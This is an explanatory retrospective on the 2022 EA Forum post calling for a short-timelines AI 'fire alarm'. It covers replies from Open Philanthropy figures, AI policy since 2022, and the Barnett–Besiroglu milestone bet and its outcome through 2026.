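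A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that thirty years and 10% fairly summarised Open Philanthropy's position around 2020. But the researcher thought the numbers had made little difference to grants for technical work, because nearly everyone prefers to plan for the more urgent scenarios, where they can have more influence. Open Philanthropy's staff also tried not to impose their views. One declined to give an opinion when the researcher asked, in case grantees started tailoring their work to it. The researcher could not remember many public communication projects that were ready for funding in 2020.

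Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, replied that his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 had allowed for a probability of 40% or 50%. He considered that range "plenty to motivate urgent action", and had spent significant time on what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He also objected to judging decisions by forecasts. A financial trader, for example, can decide well whether to buy or sell and how to hedge without a precise forecast of the price. Many of the people with the shortest timelines had wanted Open Philanthropy to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy, and he thought following their advice would have made things worse.

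That last argument doesn't count against Not Relevant, whose priority was policy. If Karnofsky was right about the value of policy work, Not Relevant's interest in computing power looks better than much of the advice Karnofsky was getting from other people with short timelines.

Yudkowsky's charge also covered EA's Oxford wing, and the replies weakened that part of it more. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* described a 2017 exercise in which eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for the arrival of AGI without seeing the others' curves. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a middle value of 2034.

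Most of this evidence is people's recollection of their own or their friends' good judgement, but some of it is on record. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that a greater than 10% chance of AGI within twenty years was an important reason for giving the subject such priority. It therefore seems unlikely that EA's leaders needed an alarm in April 2022 to realise that AGI might be near.

Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity is more convincing. One person recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously, but feared that saying so openly would convince others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous. The fear was reasonable, and a commenter raised it again under Not Relevant's post. But because the speakers kept their views confidential, outsiders could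 not tell how worried they were, which is the problem a fire alarm is supposed to solve.

### Advocacy and law since 2022

Public warnings from experts came about a year after the post. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but the labs did not pause. In May the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. These warnings were very close to the advocacy among experts that Not Relevant had called for, and they suggest that experts were easier to persuade than some critics had assumed. But they came after ChatGPT had shown everyone what language models could do, so they are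 weak evidence that the same effort would have worked in April 2022.

Restrictions on computing power have made much less progress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Both rules use computing power to decide which developers to scrutinize, but neither limits how much they can use. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls limit who can train the largest models, but they are a way of staying ahead in the race that Not Relevant hoped both countries would call off. By December 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union had set a legal limit on the computing power used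 for training.

EA organisations moved towards the post's priorities without sounding an alarm. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into the transition to AGI. It considered AGI by 2030 plausible, which most of its staff would not have expected five years earlier, and it saw a chance to influence events before laws and norms were settled. It would do little or no research into careers in unrelated fields, and it admitted that the shift was a risk and might not work. The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders, argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that the whole movement should help society through the transition, including by working on neglected subjects such as AI persuasion and the concentration of power.

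### How much the date matters

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people spend far too much time on forecasts. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), Elmore argued that the risk of catastrophe had been clearly too high and too close for at least two years, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. Elmore had seen people give up promising projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something quicker and worse. They treated the median forecast date for AGI as a deadline after which nothing counted, forgetting that a project might do good before then and that there was a large chance AGI would come later. Elmore's answer was to campaign for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development.

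A commenter agreed that people planned too much around a single year, but thought forecasts were still useful. The commenter said that most people, including many who might make the most important decisions, did not yet expect dramatic AI within the decade, and that careful forecasting had already persuaded some of them, including in governments. Elmore replied that forecasts cause panic and invite people to quibble over the numbers. The 2022 thread partly supports this, since much of it was about whether 30% was too high.

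Elmore is claiming that *C* in the calculation above is small for a well-chosen plan. That seems right for training researchers or preparing laws, but more doubtful for an indefinite pause, which would delay many benefits if the danger turned out to be decades away.

Timelines also affect how much good an action can do. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People often argue that the earliest case deserves the most effort because fewer people are preparing for it and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought replied that later dates allow more time to learn and to gather money and staff, and that EA has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year.

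Forethought also estimated that a future without a takeover is 30% to 50% more valuable if automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027, mainly because a very early and sudden transition is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could achieve that larger reduction. Funders probably could not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years.

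These estimates rest on guesses about politics, including how much influence China will have, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. The distinction between funders and people who can start at once is still useful, because Not Relevant wanted to redirect both. The post's forecast also gave later dates substantial probability. A movement with a lot of money and few experienced people had good reason to move some specialists to urgent work while it kept building for later, but much less reason to switch collectively to one campaign.

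### Later verdicts in the thread

After OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to the internet in 2023, one commenter wrote that the alarm had been entirely warranted, even if the plan would not have helped. In 2025 another wrote in a comment on *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* that "the post was right, and the pushback was wrong", and thought EA would plausibly have been better off if it had spent its influence on talking about short timelines and the risk of extinction.

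Two of the commenter's supporting facts were doubtful. The commenter wrote that ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction, but it came out on 30 November 2022, more than seven months later. The commenter also understood that Anthropic already had the first version of its chatbot Claude when Not Relevant wrote the post in April, so that "the knowledge was available to the community". Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME magazine profile, that the company had just finished training Claude in the summer of 2022. NDTV quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that an early Claude existed before ChatGPT and that the company held it back for fear of starting an arms race. That is consistent with a summer date and does not show that Claude existed in April. The commenter may have been thinking of an earlier prototype, but an unreleased model at a company of about fifty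 people was hardly common knowledge.

The errors barely weaken the commenter's main point, since seven months is still a short time and the post's view of where AI was heading has held up well. Someone raised the more serious problem in a reply, agreeing that Not Relevant had been right to update but asking what concrete action the post had proposed. This was slightly unfair, since the post had called for limits on computing power. But the person close to EA's leaders had asked much the same question in April 2022 and offered to take a good answer to them.

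## The bet offered in reply and how it came out

On 9 April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed a checkable test, which the post had lacked. They named seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would occur by a set deadline. People could bet against them at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or at 3:1 in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

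| Milestone | Threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | Above 80% in every subject | A public document must report the scores |
| A very large training run | More than 10³⁰ operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion from cloud companies, for one model | 2022 dollars; the lowest price among Google, Microsoft and Amazon; self-driving systems don't count |
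| MATH, a set of school competition problems | Above 90% | No calculators and no running of code |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | Above 80% on the competition-level problems | One program per problem, which must pass every test case |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | A gold medal | The questions clearly weren't in the training data |
| A dish-handling robot | Washes dishes, unloads an ordinary dishwasher and stacks a cabinet without breakages, in less than 120% of the average human time | Error rate below 1%; no pre-programmed movements |
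| Tesla's self-driving | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Tesla must report the figures, including mistakes that a human driver prevented |

Any result obtained by cheating, including training a model on the test questions, would be void. Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Helm-Burger wrote that he wanted to show he took his beliefs seriously. He was betting only on "frightening progress" towards explosive self-improvement by 2030, not that it would happen by then.

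### The odds

On the 2030 version, the person betting on fast progress risked three dollars to win one. If *P* is the probability that at least two milestones occur in time, Helm-Burger's expected gain in dollars was

500*P* − 1,500(1 − *P*) = 2,000*P* − 1,500.

This is positive only if *P* is above 75%, and at 80% it comes to just $100. The offerers could expect to gain on average as long as they gave slow progress more than a 25% chance. Barnett could therefore think the bet worth making, as he did, even though he put his chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%. If that chance were 60%, for instance, his side's expected gain would have been $300.

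Forecasts in the thread differed greatly. A commenter who worked with smart robots expected none of the seven milestones by 2026 and only the expensive training run by 2030. Another expected all seven by 2024 and was surprised that anyone would bet otherwise.

### Objections to the offer

Some readers complained that the bet did not contradict the post, because someone who puts the chance of extremely dangerous AI at 30% need not be 75% sure of two milestones. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so Not Relevant ought to think them much more likely than 30%, and that the even-odds bet was also open. He wrote that he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while cars still drove badly and robots could not wash dishes.

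Not Relevant explained how that might happen. An AI could be extremely good at software engineering and at pursuing goals without modelling the physical world much better than 2022 systems did. Driving and handling objects require excellent models of video and raise control problems that seem to have little to do with symbolic reasoning. In the world the post had imagined, Not Relevant thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely to be met, and that the two mathematical milestones were the only other plausible ones.

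Rough arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose two milestones are certain to be reached by 2030 in the 30% of cases where the post is right, and are reached with probability *r* in the other 70%. Their overall probability is then *P* = 0.3 + 0.7*r*, which passes 75% only if *r* is above about 64%. Whether to take the 2030 bet therefore depended mostly on how fast AI would improve if Not Relevant was wrong about the danger. The even-odds version was a better challenge because, under the same assumption, it was worth taking if *r* was above only about 29%, though its deadline came early in Not Relevant's three-to-seven-year window.

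Another objection was that money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe. Even a certain winner of the 2030 bet would earn only a third on a stake tied up for nearly eight years, and one critic thought an index fund would do better. Commenters suggested that the sceptic should pay first, as the economist Bryan Caplan had done in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the end of the world. In one version, the sceptic lends $1,000 now and gets $4,000 back later if the world survives. Ignoring interest, the borrower gains only if the chance of catastrophe is above 75%. At 30%, a fair repayment would be about $1,430. This design solves the problem of worthless winnings, but a commenter asked why the borrower would not find a cheaper loan elsewhere. It also tests belief in a catastrophe, which none of the seven milestones measured.

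A third group disliked that the reply was a bet. The offer gave no reasons for expecting slow progress, and one reader saw a huge gap between "no AGI before 2030" and "EA should not sound an alarm". Barnett answered that he had meant it only as a bet. He thought people would make far fewer bets if each one had to come with hours of written argument. That is a good defence of betting in general, but readers had some reason to take this offer as a case against the post. Barnett and Besiroglu had opened by rejecting the post's advice, and Barnett changed the title only after a moderator objected to its framing around what EA's leaders should do.

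Others thought the offer itself implied short timelines, because anyone offering even odds against an IMO gold medal, a dexterous robot and the rest within four years was treating rapid progress as quite likely. One critic added that honestly solving any of these tasks only 14 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, would be significant evidence that AGI was not many years away. By the time the sceptics lost, it might be too late for the warning to help.

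Barnett disagreed about what the milestones meant. AI had been mastering benchmarks since 2012, and each time researchers had invented harder ones. He saw "a huge gap" between good test scores and a large effect on the economy, and he didn't expect a fast takeoff to close it. He and Besiroglu had chosen benchmarks because people who disagreed about takeoff could still agree that AI would do well on them before AGI arrived.

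### How Barnett changed his mind

The first result to hurt Barnett's chances came in June 2022, when Google announced Minerva, a language model specialised in mathematics. It solved more than 50% of the MATH problems, whereas the previous best score that Barnett knew of was 6.9%. He lowered his chances of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which are exactly the break-even probabilities for those bets.

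Barnett then downloaded the dataset, which he had not done before offering the bet. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, but found that many problems needed only a standard formula. The 6.9% score had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model. He concluded that the test was easy rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics, and brought his median date for AGI forward by only a few years. One person who had taken the bet thought this change was too small, because Minerva had revealed abilities that existing models must already have had, and proposed a second bet with a substitute for MATH. Barnett declined, saying that he had been too careless the first time.

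By November he thought he would probably lose the bet. The following month, in *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI and a most likely date of around 2035. He dated its arrival to the first year the world economy grows by more than 30%, or to an event of comparable significance. The median is much later than the most likely date because he allowed for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he and others were fundamentally wrong about the subject. He leaned towards a date before 2039 if there were no such setbacks.

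His main reason was that language models could reason better than he had believed. He had expected them to have great trouble with long chains of inference, in which one mistake spoils the result, but using ChatGPT persuaded him that this was no harder than tasks they were already making progress on. He described the change as a correction of his ignorance, because he had never been good at prompting GPT-3. A forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition. He also thought that companies might raise their training budgets to between $10 billion and $100 billion sooner than he had assumed, and that AI might speed up its own development. He now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years, not 20.

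Barnett wrote that AI could be competent, general and dangerous well before it could produce 30% growth, so his 2047 forecast did not commit him to thinking that danger was decades away. Not Relevant's three to seven years was a forecast of something else.

In a retrospective on the bet, Barnett criticized almost all of his choices. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, and scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years. (A reader objected that 80% was still a hard target, since average human raters scored only about 35%.) The computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months and would easily pass the threshold if that continued. About 80% of the problems in MATH were routine. DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, its programming system, had shown that an incorrect program could pass all the APPS tests. A gold medal at the IMO was perhaps easier than he had been led to believe,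 and he had not understood how many miles per mistake human-level driving meant. He still defended his choice of the dish-handling robot.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, with an average of 86.4% on MMLU, and people began to tell Barnett that he had lost. He pointed out that the bet required 80% in every subject. When someone else cited a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, he replied that the money had to be spent on training a single model. But he didn't look forward to years of such arguments, and thought that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. He conceded on 16 March, and Besiroglu didn't concede until 23 December 2023. Both paid, and one of the winners promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research.

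A reader suggested that Barnett should now accept Not Relevant's window of 2025 to 2029. Barnett refused, because whether the window was right depended on what people meant by AGI. His median forecast had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition.

### The milestones in December 2026

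When Barnett conceded, nobody had shown that any of the seven milestones had been reached. Two of them fell before 2026.

A model had passed the 90% threshold on MATH by 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a score of 94.8% for the reasoning model o1. A strict referee might have questioned that score. According to *HARP* (2024), which introduces a harder set of maths problems, it comes from MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems, and the announcement does not say whether o1 could use tools. Commenters on the bet also disagreed about whether models had seen MATH problems in training. One cited a study in which scores fell when the researchers changed the problems, and another replied that changing the numbers in a problem often makes it harder. These doubts probably would not have delayed the outcome for long, since, as OpenAI noted, leading models did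 so well on MATH that it no longer told them apart.

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The bet used the criteria in Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which required the AI to be built before the competition and to keep to the time limits. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had given this an 8% chance of happening by 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. On 21 July, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems. VentureBeat reported that the organisers had graded the answers themselves. OpenAI had announced a gold-level result two days earlier. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes one of its researchers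 as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Both systems scored 35 out of 42. The problems were new, which addresses the worry about training data. A prediction market on Christiano's question then resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

The mark looked modest a year later, when Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a Chinese social media company's model had achieved the first perfect score by an AI.

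So Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost both bets even if they had never conceded. But judging by these two results, the 2026 bet was closer than it looked in March 2023. The second milestone was met with little more than five months left, and a well-informed forecaster had given it an 8% chance.

MMLU's answer key is unreliable. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had experts check 100 questions from each subject. In virology, 57% of the questions had flaws, and for 33% the official answer was wrong. A model that always gave the true answer would therefore score at most about 67% on that sample. To reach 80%, it would have to repeat at least 13 of the key's 33 wrong answers. It could hardly do that without having seen the key, which the bet ruled out.

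The best models of 2024 scored about 60% in virology against the original answer key and up to 93% on the questions without errors. Barnett's doubt about GPT-4 was justified, as a June 2023 version scored only 60% in virology. Unless the bettors had agreed to use corrected answers, probably no honest model could have reached this milestone, however capable.

No training run had clearly met the bet's milestone either. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly one two-thousandth of the bet's 10³⁰. Epoch AI estimated the run's cost by two methods and got $490 million both times. One method used chip depreciation and electricity prices, whereas the bet used cloud companies' prices, which also include their profit. Somebody could therefore have argued for a higher figure, but it would have had to be about twice as high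 to meet the bet's cost threshold.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, and the most expensive training run in it still cost only hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies do not publish what they spend on every model, so a more expensive run may have gone unreported. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, well before the second bet's deadline. Still, Barnett was too pessimistic about his chances on this milestone, which he had expected to lose easily if the trend lasted until 2026.

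Whether the remaining three milestones were met is unconfirmed, but they were not needed to decide the bet. A high score on APPS would mean less than it seems to, because some of its tests are faulty. The robot and Tesla milestones depend on published statistics as well as on the technology. A video of a robot stacking plates would not count without its error rate and timing, and Tesla would have to disclose how often people had to intervene. One commenter warned in 2022 that engineers might become able to build the robot and never bother. Another wrote in 2025 that all the benchmark and maths milestones had been met, which is almost certainly wrong for MMLU, and that only the two "real world" ones remained.
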